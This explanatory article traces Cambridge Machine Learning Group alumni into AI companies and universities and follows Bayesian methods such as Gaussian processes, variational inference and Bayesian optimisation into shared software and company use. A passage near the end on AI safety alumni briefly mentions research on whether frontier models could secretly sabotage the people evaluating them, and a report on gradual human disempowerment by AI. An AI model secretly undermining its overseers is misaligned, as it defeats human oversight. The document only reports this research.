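# Cambridge Machine Learning Group alumni in AI companies and universities, and the methods they took with them

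## The Cambridge group, its methods and where its members went

The Machine Learning Group is part of the Department of Engineering at the University of Cambridge. Machine learning is the study of computer programs that improve by fitting data. The group specialises in probabilistic machine learning, in which a model gives each possible answer a probability, indicating how uncertain the answer is. According to the group's own list of former members, a little over half now work at companies, most often at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and most of the rest hold university posts.

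The Cambridge Machine Learning Group is part of the Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory. On its *About Us* page, the group names Bayesian approaches to modelling and inference as its particular strengths. Its published list of research topics is much broader and includes machine hearing, bioinformatics and fairness as well as Monte Carlo methods.

Zoubin Ghahramani headed the group when the statistician Daniel Roy held a fellowship there, according to *Dan Roy aka daniel roy, daniel m roy, droy*, a mirror of Roy's home page. The University of Cambridge lists Ghahramani as both Professor of Information Engineering and a Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind. He also spent some years at Uber. Carl Rasmussen, a professor in the group, runs its parent laboratory. Richard Turner, also a professor, writes in *Rich Turner* that he leads work on AI weather prediction at the Alan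 Turing Institute. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge and Harvard before he joined the Cambridge staff. An older page of the Cambridge ELLIS unit lists him as a university lecturer, but that title may be out of date.

Rasmussen, Turner and Hernández-Lobato are all on Ghahramani's list of his former students and postdocs, which is still on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group site and was last modified in September 2017. Rasmussen's entry has a mark for shared supervision. This common history probably partly explains why the group has a recognisable outlook.

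### Learning as inference

The Cambridge group treats learning as working out the probable values of unobserved quantities from observed data. On his home page, Carl Edward Rasmussen calls for "principled approaches to learning and decision making based on Bayesian inference".

Suppose 80% of a factory's machines are sound and the rest are worn. Sound machines have a 10% defect rate and worn ones have a 40% defect rate. An inspector picks a machine at random, takes two parts from it and finds both defective. How likely is the machine to be worn?

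Before the inspection, the prior probabilities are 0.8 that the machine is sound and 0.2 that it is worn. The inspection finds two defective parts. A sound machine produces two defective parts with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a worn one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Multiplying each figure by its prior gives 0.008 and 0.032. Their sum, 0.04, is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over its prior. Dividing 0.008 and 0.032 by 0.04 gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's unknowns given the data, which is 0.2 for sound and 0.8 for worn.

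Statisticians also use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. A simpler model in which every machine is sound gives the two defective parts a probability of 0.01, a quarter of what the two-machine model gives them, so the data favour the two-machine model by four to one. If both parts had been fine, the simpler model would have given them a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two-machine model 0.72. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the more flexible model only when the data support it, without a separate penalty for complexity.

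The unknown in this example has two possible values, but an unknown can also be a whole function, such as the temperature at every point along a road. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the expected correlation between the outputs at any two inputs. Someone who expects temperature to vary smoothly picks a kernel that is close to 1 for neighbouring points and falls towards 0 for distant ones.

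Suppose the temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of one degree, and an exact thermometer at one spot reads two degrees above average. At a nearby point, where the kernel gives a correlation of 0.8, the prediction is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 degrees above average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. At a far point with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 degrees above average and the standard deviation is 0.995, almost the same as with no measurement. The error bar widens automatically away from the data. With n observations, the standard calculation works on an n-by-n matrix and takes time that grows as n³, so doubling the data means eight times the work. Researchers use "sparse approximations", which Rasmussen lists among the recent advances in the field, to reduce this work.

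Cost is also the reason for variational inference. The factory's marginal likelihood was a sum of two terms. In a neural network with a million unknown weights it becomes an integral over a million dimensions, which nobody can compute, and without it there is no exact posterior either. Variational inference replaces the intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, and finds that member by optimisation. Write x for the data, z for the unknowns and q(z) for a candidate from the simple family. Then

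log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z)‖p(z)).

The left side is the log of the marginal likelihood. The first term on the right is the average log-probability of the data when z comes from q, which is higher when q explains the data better. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The inequality holds because p(x) equals the average under q of p(x|z)p(z)/q(z), and the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the log, since the logarithm curves downwards.

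We can check this with the factory example. The natural log of 0.04 is about −3.22. If q copies the prior, its divergence from the prior is zero and the right side is −4.05. If q splits its probability evenly between sound and worn, the right side is −3.44. The true posterior, 0.2 and 0.8, gives −3.22 exactly. The gap between the two sides is always the divergence from q to the true posterior, so raising the bound moves q towards that posterior without anyone having to calculate it. In large models the simple family seldom contains the true posterior, so some gap remains. The resulting q is often too narrow, which makes the model overconfident.

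Researchers across the group use the same few tools. The University of Cambridge's profile *Professor Richard E. Turner* lists Gaussian processes, variational methods and Bayesian optimisation among his interests. Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model of the results so far to choose the next costly experiment.

### The former members list

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group keeps an online list of former members and their current posts. On 24 July 2026, the list had 109 names.

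| Employer on the list | Former members |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 17 |
| Other Alphabet companies (Google, Waymo, Isomorphic Labs) | 4 |
| Microsoft Research | 5 |
| Meta | 3 |
| Apple | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Uber | 0 |
| Other companies | 23 |
| **All companies** | **57** |
| **Universities** | **43** |
| **Public institutes and non-profits** | **5** |
| **No employer given** | **4** |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for 21 of the 57 company posts. The 23 people at "other companies" are scattered across employers such as McLaren Racing, Marks and Spencer, Spotify and AstraZeneca, which have one each. The sorting involves some judgement, since two of the 43 academics also have a company post on the list, and the university figure includes one person at Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

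The count of zero for Uber is misleading because the group's list gives only current posts. It has Yunus Saatçi at the trading company Robinhood, but Rasmussen's own list of former students has him at Uber AI Labs. The count also leaves out Ghahramani's time at Uber, because he is listed as staff and not as a former member.

Many entries are also out of date. The group's list has Andrew Gordon Wilson as an assistant professor at Cornell, whereas Rasmussen has him as an associate professor at New York University. The list's July copy still places Neil Houlsby at Google DeepMind in Zürich, seventeen months after he left in February 2025 to run Anthropic's new office there. Davies (2025) reported the move for Euronews in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*, and Anthropic later described Houlsby as the office's leader.

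Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's entry is even more out of date. It lists him as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, in charge of work on catastrophic risks. He left that job in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported from his LinkedIn announcement. By July 2025 he was Head of Recruiting, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI has since given the preparedness job to Dylan Scandinaro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Quiñonero Candela may have moved again in February 2026, to a technical post at OpenAI, but the evidence is Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a machine-generated profile whose heading calls him a CEO.

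For three other people the employer on the list is right and something else is missing:

- Roy is an assistant professor at Toronto on the list. He is in fact a full professor, on leave, and Roy gives his present position as visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in London, which he joined after stepping down as research director of Toronto's Vector Institute on 31 December 2025.
- David Duvenaud, also an assistant professor at Toronto on the list, is an associate professor. Duvenaud, in *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, mentions a long sabbatical at Anthropic too.
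- Shixiang Shane Gu is a research scientist at Google DeepMind on the list. Gu describes himself as a senior staff research scientist there and adds a spell on OpenAI's ChatGPT team, of which the list has nothing.

All six entries checked have something stale or missing. They are for prominent people who change jobs often, so the rate for the whole list could well be lower. But the July 2026 copy also lists John Cunningham and Peter Orbanz as assistant professors at Columbia, as Ghahramani's list did nearly nine years earlier.

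Other lists can also be out of date. Rasmussen's has Mark van der Wilk at Imperial College and Rowan McAllister as a postdoc at Berkeley, while the group's list has them in more senior posts, van der Wilk as an associate professor at Oxford and McAllister as a staff research scientist at Waymo. Employers' pages have the same problem. A University of Toronto page is headed "Associate Professor" but calls Duvenaud an assistant professor in the text below. When two undated pages disagree, only a dated announcement can settle which is current.

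These errors happen to cancel out in the Google DeepMind count, where removing Houlsby and adding Roy as a visitor leaves the total at 17. The split between companies and universities is less reliable. Between Ghahramani's 2017 list and the 2026 one, Katherine Heller moved from Duke University to Google and Sinead Williamson from the University of Texas at Austin to Apple, while nobody on both lists moved from a company to a university. An outdated academic entry is therefore more likely to miss a move into industry than an outdated industry entry is to miss a move out of it, so the company figure of 57 is probably a little low.

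### Company work outside the group's methods

Even a complete and accurate list of former members would not show what they work on. Some of their best-known work at companies has little to do with Bayesian inference or kernel methods.

Houlsby became known at Google for his work on adapters and the vision transformer. Adapters are small trainable layers that engineers insert into a large trained network. The network's original weights stay fixed, so learning a new task takes only a little extra training. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. According to Greater Zurich Area, the region's investment agency, his office at Anthropic works on large language models, focusing on those that handle images as well as text.

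Gu began his doctorate in 2014 under Turner, Ghahramani and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Some of his early papers follow the Cambridge group's approach, for instance *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2015), with Ghahramani and Turner. He then moved into robotics and later to language models. In a 2022 paper, he and his co-authors found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improves a language model's reasoning. He worked on safety and evaluation for GPT-4 at OpenAI, according to *Shane Gu*, a conference biography from AI Engineer, and he now leads a team that works on reasoning for Google's Gemini models.

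Gu did not break completely with probabilistic methods. With Eric Jang and Ben Poole, he developed Gumbel-Softmax, a method for training models that have discrete unknowns. The usual training procedure needs smooth changes, but choosing one category out of several is a jump. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the jump with a smooth sample and gradually sharpens it. Researchers can use it to fit such models by variational inference. Jang and Poole are not on the Cambridge list, however, so it is hard to call Gumbel-Softmax a Cambridge method.

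Matej Balog changed subject more sharply. In 2016 he published *The Mondrian Kernel* with Ghahramani, Roy and others. At Google DeepMind he is best known as a co-author of AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for new algorithms.

Several former members took posts in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Quiñonero Candela held the most senior company post among them. The list gives Adrià Garriga-Alonso as a research scientist at FAR AI, a non-profit that works on safety. It gives academic titles for Yarin Gal, at Oxford, and David Krueger, at Mila. But Gal has also been a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Krueger wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Duvenaud and others. The report argues that people could gradually lose their influence as machines replace them in work and decision-making, even if no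 AI tries to seize power.

David Duvenaud led the Alignment Evaluations team at Anthropic, according to LawZero's page on him, and MATS's page on him dates his sabbatical there to 2023–2024. He worked with Anthropic's researchers on *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), which presents tests for whether a model could secretly undermine the people checking it. This experimental work on finished language models is very different from his doctoral work at Cambridge under Rasmussen and Ghahramani.

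Two of his other papers from the same year draw on the Cambridge ideas. *Experts Don't Cheat* trains a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question, and shows it the first answer before it predicts the second. A model that already predicts the true distribution of answers does no better after seeing the first one, so the size of any improvement measures what the model hasn't learned. *LLM Processes* uses a language model to make probabilistic numerical predictions at any chosen input, as a Gaussian process does. His co-authors on that paper include James Requeima, another former member of the group, and Turner.

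### Three routes for a method

Duvenaud's record shows why a job title is poor evidence that someone took a method to a new employer. The title gives the person's employer and rank, but it doesn't show whether the person still works on the method, whether the company uses it, or whether the company already had it.

Dates of employment don't help much either, because ideas could pass between Cambridge and companies, in either direction, without anyone changing jobs. Gu writes in *Shane Gu* that as a doctoral student he was already collaborating with researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind, had done an internship at Google Brain, and drew part of his funding from a Google research award. He wrote his 2017 paper on Q-Prop, a method for learning by trial and error, with Ghahramani, Turner and two of those collaborators, Timothy Lillicrap and Sergey Levine. Turner and Hernández-Lobato have been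 visiting researchers at Microsoft Research while employed at Cambridge.

Some of the methods that members took from Cambridge were ones they had brought with them. Roy had helped define the probabilistic programming language Church and completed his doctorate at MIT before he arrived. Quiñonero Candela's doctorate is from the Technical University of Denmark, and the only Cambridge post on his Stackforce profile is seven months as a guest lecturer in 2012.

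A method can get from Cambridge into a company by three routes. In the first, someone who worked on the method in the group joins the company and builds it into something there. Good evidence for this is the same name on the Cambridge paper and later on the company's paper or code. Shakir Mohamed, who took variational inference to Google DeepMind, is an obvious candidate.

Methods also reach companies through software, because engineers can install a library and use its method without meeting the people who wrote it. Company code or documentation that names the library is evidence of such use. Former members, including Wilson and Alexander Matthews, also write such libraries, but separate evidence is needed for who wrote a library and who uses it.

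The last way a method can reach a company is through a published paper, which company researchers read before writing their own version. A citation is the usual evidence of this, but it is weak because researchers cite plenty of work they never use. A company paper that describes the method as a working part of the company's system is much better evidence, especially if none of the paper's authors came from Cambridge.

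In practice the routes overlap, because the person who joins the company has often written both the paper and the library. If the company's engineers could have learned the method from a book without the hire, the new colleague may have saved them only some months. That is a serious possibility with Gaussian processes, because Rasmussen and Chris Williams published the textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, in 2006 and offer it free online, and Rasmussen maintains a free software toolbox with Hannes Nickisch.

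## Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation in shared software

The computation needed for exact Gaussian process inference grows with the cube of the number of observations. 10,000 observations require about 10¹² operations, and companies often have millions of observations. Two former members of the Cambridge group, Alexander Matthews and Andrew Gordon Wilson, worked on this problem early in their careers, and both put their methods into free software. Matthews used variational inference, while Wilson mostly used faster linear algebra.

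### Inducing points and GPflow

Matthews worked with inducing points, a small set of m inputs that summarise the full data. If temperature varies smoothly along a road, a hundred well-placed values determine most of the curve, even when there are many thousands of readings. The algorithm finds a distribution over the function's values at the m points and uses the kernel to fill in the rest. For n data points, this reduces the number of operations to about nm². With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 10⁸ operations, ten thousand times fewer than the exact calculation.

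In 2009 Michalis Titsias proposed positioning the m inducing points by maximising the variational lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. This became the standard method, but *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* (Matthews, Hensman and colleagues, 2015) identified a flaw in its usual justification. The inducing points appear both in the approximation and in the posterior it is meant to match, so moving them seems to change that posterior too. The standard defence was that adding inducing points leaves the original model unchanged, and that inference in the enlarged model must therefore be equivalent to inference in the original. The paper showed that the second claim does not follow from the first.

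Their replacement argument compares distributions over whole functions. A function has infinitely many values, and ordinary integration breaks down in infinitely many dimensions, so they defined the divergence through the ratio of one probability distribution to the other. Nearly all the infinitely many values then cancel, which leaves

KL(Q‖posterior) = KL(q(u)‖p(u)) − E_Q[log p(y|f)] + log p(y).

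Here Q denotes the approximate distribution over functions f, u the function values at the inducing points, and y the data. The first two terms on the right are Titsias's bound with its sign reversed, and the last is constant for a given kernel. Raising the bound therefore brings Q closer to the true posterior over the entire function. Moving the inducing points does not change that posterior, so tuning their positions cannot itself cause overfitting. This guarantee can fail when the inducing variables are extra quantities added to the model, unless the function fully determines them.

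The proof did not change Titsias's algorithm or show how large m, the number of inducing points, should be. *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) partly answers that question by showing that, for smooth kernels and data concentrated in a small region, the approximation is still reliable when m is far smaller than n, the number of data points.

Matthews was also a founding developer of GPflow, a Gaussian process library that uses variational inference as its main approximation. Matthews, van der Wilk and colleagues built it on TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks, because TensorFlow computes derivatives automatically and runs on graphics processors (*GPflow*, 2016). In a timing test, they estimated that training a classifier of handwritten digits would take about 41 hours on six processor threads and about 5 hours with a graphics processor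 added. Without the graphics processor, GPflow ran at about the same speed as GPy, the older library that inspired its interface, so the gain came from being able to use one.

TensorFlow could not yet differentiate the Cholesky decomposition, a matrix factorisation central to most Gaussian process calculations. The GPflow team wrote code for this and a routine for solving triangular systems on graphics processors, and contributed both to TensorFlow. Matthews won a Google open source award for his part. Google's library therefore included code from Cambridge before he joined DeepMind, where he worked on sampling methods. This is good evidence of methods spreading through software, but only for linear algebra, which has many other uses, so it doesn't show whether anyone at Google was running Gaussian processes.

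There is more direct evidence at Secondmind, a company in Cambridge, that software moved with its authors. In *GPflux* (2021), Dutordoir, Salimbeni and colleagues, most of them Secondmind staff, present a library for deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one Gaussian process into the next. GPflux takes most of its Gaussian process components from GPflow, and Mark van der Wilk and James Hensman helped write both libraries.

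Matthews completed his doctorate under Ghahramani in 2017, according to his Mathematics Genealogy Project entry, *Alexander Graeme de Garis Matthews*, with a thesis on scalable variational inference for Gaussian processes.

### A kernel that finds its own patterns

Wilson was a doctoral student at Cambridge from 2009 to 2014. Rasmussen lists him as a former student, although Wilson wrote most of his early Cambridge papers with Ghahramani. His thesis was *Covariance kernels for fast automatic pattern discovery and extrapolation with Gaussian processes*.

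With most standard kernels, predictions far beyond the data return to the average, even when the data contain an obvious repeating pattern. People usually fix this by spotting the pattern and writing a kernel for it. Rasmussen and Williams do this in their textbook for the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, with separate terms for the rising trend, the seasonal cycle and medium-term irregularities.

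Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, automated that step. Their spectral mixture kernel is, for a single input,

k(τ) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π²τ²v_q) cos(2πτμ_q),

where τ is the gap between two inputs. Each component q has a weight w_q, a frequency μ_q and a variance v_q. The cosine makes the correlation rise and fall with a period of 1/μ_q, and the exponential makes the pattern fade over long gaps. Take monthly data with a yearly cycle, so that μ = 1/12. If √v is 0.01, the component has a correlation of 0.75 at a gap of one year and practically none at ten years. If √v is 0.001, the correlation is still 0.75 at ten years, and the model carries the cycle far into the future. With enough components the formula can approximate any stationary kernel, meaning any kernel that depends only on the gap between inputs.

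Wilson and Adams trained the kernel on the first 200 months of the Mauna Loa record and predicted the next 301. They started with ten components and set all the parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, which shrank three components to nothing. The mean squared error was 9.5, against 980 for the best of four standard kernels, so a typical error was about ten times smaller. On airline passenger numbers, with 96 months for training and 48 for testing, the mean squared error was 460, against 4,200 for the best standard kernel.

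The comparison included four simple off-the-shelf kernels but left out an important competitor, the textbook's hand-built kernel for the same carbon dioxide data. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that the algorithm can do the expert's job unaided, but not that it does the job better. The test series were also short, as Wilson and three co-authors, including the former Cambridge member John Cunningham, acknowledged in *GPatt* (2013). That paper extended the kernel to several inputs.

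### KISS-GP and GPyTorch

To speed up inference on larger datasets, Wilson and Nickisch (2015), in *Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Structured Gaussian Processes (KISS-GP)*, place the inducing points on a regular grid. The algorithm calculates the kernel exactly between grid points and interpolates for the data points in between. Each data point needs only a few neighbouring grid points, and the even spacing gives the grid's matrix a repeating structure that fast algorithms can exploit. Computing time grows in proportion to n, the number of data points, whereas the usual inducing-point methods take time proportional to nm², where m is the number of inducing points. The method's weakness is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 100 points along each of five inputs makes ten billion grid points.

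By then Wilson was at Carnegie Mellon University, but many of the techniques he used came from Cambridge. In *Thoughts on Massively Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2015), Wilson, Christoph Dann and Hannes Nickisch credit Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen for inducing-point methods, and Yunus Saatçi's Cambridge thesis for the algebra of structured matrices.

Wilson moved to Cornell in 2016 and next worked on a general library, *GPyTorch* (Gardner, Pleiss and colleagues, 2018), which avoids the n³ factorisation. It starts from a guess at the solution and improves it in rounds, each of which multiplies the n-by-n matrix by a few vectors. A round takes about n² operations, which graphics processors perform quickly. An exact answer would take n rounds, or about n³ operations in total, so the saving depends on stopping early. The library also uses a rough approximation of the matrix, which is easy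 to compute, to reduce the number of rounds.

Exact inference ran up to 20 times faster than with the standard factorisation on datasets of up to 3,000 points. On datasets of up to 500,000 points, the interpolation framework behind KISS-GP ran up to 15 times faster, and Titsias's method up to 4 times faster. GPyTorch therefore includes both Wilson's own approach and the variational one that Matthews had worked on.

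### Bayesian optimisation at Meta

Speed matters in Bayesian optimisation because the program consults the model over and over before each experiment. Suppose engineers are tuning a system and each trial takes a day. After a few trials, a Gaussian process gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the score of every untested setting. An acquisition function turns those two numbers into a measure of how worthwhile a trial would be. The most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new score would beat the best so far, f*, counting a worse score as zero:

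EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. Suppose the best score so far is 0.50. One candidate has a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected improvement is about 0.011. Another has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.10. It will probably do worse than the current best, but it could do much better, and its expected improvement is about 0.031. The program therefore tries the second candidate. The method needs good uncertainty estimates as well as good predictions, because if the model's error bars are too narrow, the program will pass over such candidates and settle on a result too early.

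The formula covers one candidate at a time and a single score. Engineers often want to run several trials in parallel or balance accuracy against speed. *BoTorch* (Balandat, Karrer and colleagues, 2019) handles these cases by drawing random samples from the posterior and averaging the improvement over them. Fresh samples at every step would make the average fluctuate, so BoTorch draws them once and reuses them. This makes the problem smooth, so standard optimisers can solve it quickly.

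BoTorch's developers tested it against three other libraries, with every library on its defaults, and found that BoTorch's algorithms tended to find good settings in fewer trials. They had also hoped to examine GPFlowOpt, which builds on GPflow, but could not install it alongside current versions of GPflow and TensorFlow.

Six of BoTorch's seven authors worked at Facebook, now Meta. The seventh was Wilson, by then at New York University, who had already received a $130,000 research award from Facebook in 2018. BoTorch's Gaussian processes run on GPyTorch, which runs on PyTorch, a neural-network library developed at Facebook. In *Open-sourcing Ax and BoTorch*, Bakshy, Balandat and Kashin (2019) released BoTorch to the public together with Ax, a platform that manages whole experiments.

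Meta (2025) reports that thousands of its developers use Ax, that Ax relies on BoTorch, and that by default it combines a Gaussian process with a form of expected improvement. Its examples include:

- shrinking language models to fit on the first Ray-Ban Stories glasses
- tuning recommender systems
- choosing the mixture of data for training AI models
- designing a low-carbon concrete that builders then used at one of Meta's data centres

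*Ax* (Olson, Santorella and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the software as in use "at scale at Meta". These are Meta's accounts of its own product, and they don't quantify the savings. But a company is a reliable source on which software it runs, and the chain from GPyTorch through BoTorch to Ax is about as well documented as such chains get.

Wilson's CV lists no job at Meta, so the methods reached Meta mainly through software. Collaboration also played a part, because he co-wrote BoTorch with the people who would use it. He had also written two papers on scalable Gaussian processes, in 2017 and 2018, with David Eriksson, whom Meta names among Ax's creators.

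### Tuning AlphaGo

DeepMind was using Bayesian optimisation before BoTorch existed. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind used it to tune AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The tuned settings control how AlphaGo searches through possible moves.

The AlphaGo team first tuned one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value. Each value took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. This method would also have missed good combinations, because the best value of one setting often depended on another. The team switched to a Gaussian process with expected improvement and played only 50 games per trial against a fixed version of AlphaGo. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about seven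 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The team gave the model this error along with each result, so that a lucky run would have less effect on its predictions.

The best-known result is a rise in AlphaGo's win rate from 50% to 66.5% before the Lee Sedol match. According to the paper's abstract, this came from tuning the latest agent. In the detailed results, the 66.5% comes from tuning the formula that divides thinking time between moves, against an opponent that spent a fixed 30 seconds on each. Tuning the search settings raised the win rate to 63.2% in one round of development and 64.4% in another. The gains were much larger for the very fast players that generated training data, at 129 to 300 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A lead of 300 points corresponds to winning about 85% of games. All these figures come from games between versions of AlphaGo, so the benefit against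 a human could have been different.

Tuning also influenced the design. AlphaGo evaluated positions with both a neural network and roll-outs, which are quick simulated games played to the end. In successive versions, the optimiser gave the network more weight, and the team eventually dropped roll-outs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind also tuned AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, with Bayesian optimisation and reused its settings for AlphaZero.

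Chen and colleagues at DeepMind got much of what they needed from a shared package and a textbook. They modified Spearmint, an earlier package, and cite Rasmussen and Williams's textbook for Gaussian processes. Ryan Adams co-wrote the paper underlying Spearmint and also worked with Wilson on the spectral mixture kernel.

### Where the marginal likelihood misleads

Gaussian process users normally set the kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood, as Wilson did for the Mauna Loa data. In 2022 his group at New York University published *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, in which Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues criticise using the same quantity to choose between trained models. They argue that it measures how probable the data were under the prior, before any learning, whereas someone choosing a model usually wants to know how well it will predict new data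 after learning.

The difference is easiest to see when the marginal likelihood is written as a product of the probabilities a model gives each data point, given the earlier ones. Suppose model A gives each of four data points a probability of 0.5. Model B starts with a vague prior and gives the first point only 0.01, but it learns fast and gives the other three 0.9 each. The products are 0.0625 for A and about 0.0073 for B, so A's marginal likelihood is more than eight times higher, even though B is the better choice for predicting a fifth point. Four more data points at the same probabilities would put B ahead, but a neural network with a vague prior over millions of weights can have a far larger initial disadvantage to overcome.

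Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early terms and call the result the conditional marginal likelihood. Without the first point, B scores higher, by 0.729 to 0.125. In their experiments on neural networks, the ordinary marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with performance on new data, so choosing the network with the highest score could mean choosing a worse one. The conditional version followed performance more closely over a range of dataset sizes. It also worked well for setting the many parameters of deep kernel learning, in which a neural network processes the inputs before they reach a Gaussian process.

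It's unclear how much of the failure on neural networks is due to the marginal likelihood itself. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and the paper finds that a common approximation is badly suited to choosing architectures. But the four-point example involves no approximation, so the basic objection still holds. The remedy also has a drawback, which is that users must decide how many early points to leave out.

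The critique is partly aimed at the Cambridge tradition. Lotfi and colleagues count Rasmussen and Williams's textbook, along with one of Wilson's own papers from 2016, among the works that treat the marginal likelihood as a nearly complete solution to model choice. They still defend the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses and for learning Gaussian process kernels, where they say it works much better than holding back part of the data for testing. In the Mauna Loa experiment, it is used to learn the kernel. Lotfi and colleagues' paper won an outstanding paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

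### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a neural network with one hidden layer and random weights behaves like a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. The network's output is a sum of many small random contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Matthews, Hron, Mark Rowland, Turner and Ghahramani, extended the result to networks with several hidden layers. One can calculate the kernel of the limiting Gaussian process layer by layer, using the previous layer's kernel each time.

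The theorem concerns untrained random networks in the limit of infinite width, so the team also compared Bayesian networks of realistic size with the matching Gaussian processes. In some cases the predictions agreed very closely. The team questioned whether such agreement is desirable, because a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't learn new features from data, and learning features is a large part of why deep networks are useful.

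### Wilson's group today

Wilson is now a professor at New York University and has also worked with Amazon's supply-chain group as an Amazon Scholar since 2020. At Amazon he works on foundation models for forecasting, large models trained on many time series so that they can forecast new ones. The task is much the same as with the Mauna Loa record, but the tools have changed. The method in one of his 2025 papers converts time series into tokens, the units that language models process.

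Much of Wilson's recent research is about why very large networks predict well on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. His 2025 papers include *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. The second is part of a line of work on generalisation bounds, which are mathematical guarantees on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. He also lists "epiplexity", a new measure of information intended for selecting training data, among his main current interests. He has worked on Bayesian neural networks too.

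The Cambridge list of former members does not cover the second generation, such as Wilson's own former students. New York University lists Marc Finzi at OpenAI, and Sanae Lotfi and Polina Kirichenko at Meta's FAIR laboratory. Pavel Izmailov divides his time between the university and Anthropic. Samuel Stanton founded Coefficient Bio, which Anthropic has since bought. Stanton's papers with Wilson include work on Bayesian optimisation for designing biological sequences, so he may well have taken that method to Coefficient Bio, but a list of papers can't confirm this.

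## Variational inference and generative models at Google DeepMind

Variational inference seems to have come to DeepMind with a person, Shakir Mohamed, whereas Gaussian processes reached companies mainly through shared software. Mohamed did his doctorate at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani from 2007 to 2011, spent two years at the University of British Columbia, and joined DeepMind in 2013, when it was a small start-up. He is now a research director there.

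Mohamed's thesis, *Generalised Bayesian Matrix Factorisation*, covers methods that explain a large table with a few hidden quantities. For a table of film ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, factorisation gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so a viewer with (2, 1) and a film with (1.5, 0.5) get 3.5. The Bayesian version keeps a posterior over the hidden numbers, so its predictions are less certain for a viewer who has rated only two films. His early work at DeepMind also explained data with hidden quantities, but it replaced the multiplication with a deep neural network.

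### Gradients through random variables

In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014), Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra trained networks to generate data such as images of handwritten digits. Their model draws hidden variables z from a standard normal distribution and passes them through a network, which outputs a probability for each pixel. Training the model requires the posterior of z for each image, which cannot be computed exactly.

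They therefore added a second network, the recognition model, which takes an image and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian that approximates the posterior of z. Many earlier methods ran a separate optimisation for each data point, whereas a trained recognition model needs only one pass, even for a new image. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the variational lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

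The difficulty is that the bound contains an average over random draws of z, and the recognition model sets the distribution those draws come from. Training needs to know how the average would change if μ moved slightly, but a random draw has no obvious derivative. Rezende and his co-authors wrote each draw as

z = μ + σε,

where ε comes from a standard bell curve that never changes. All the randomness is now in ε, and z is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the usual training procedure for neural networks works.

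Suppose μ = 3 and σ = 1, and we want the derivative with respect to μ of the average of z². The true average is μ² + σ² = 10, so the true derivative is 2μ = 6. The derivative for a single draw is 2(μ + σε). Draws of ε = 0.5 and ε = −0.5 give 7 and 5, whose mean is 6.

The match is exact because the two draws are symmetrical, but the method also works well with ordinary draws. An older estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies each value of z² by (z − μ)/σ². The same two draws then give 6.125 and −3.125, with a mean of 1.5. The mean would approach 6 with many more draws. According to Rezende and colleagues, the variance of REINFORCE grows in proportion to the number of hidden variables, while the variance of their own estimator stays below a fixed limit. This difference matters a great deal for a network with hundreds of hidden variables.

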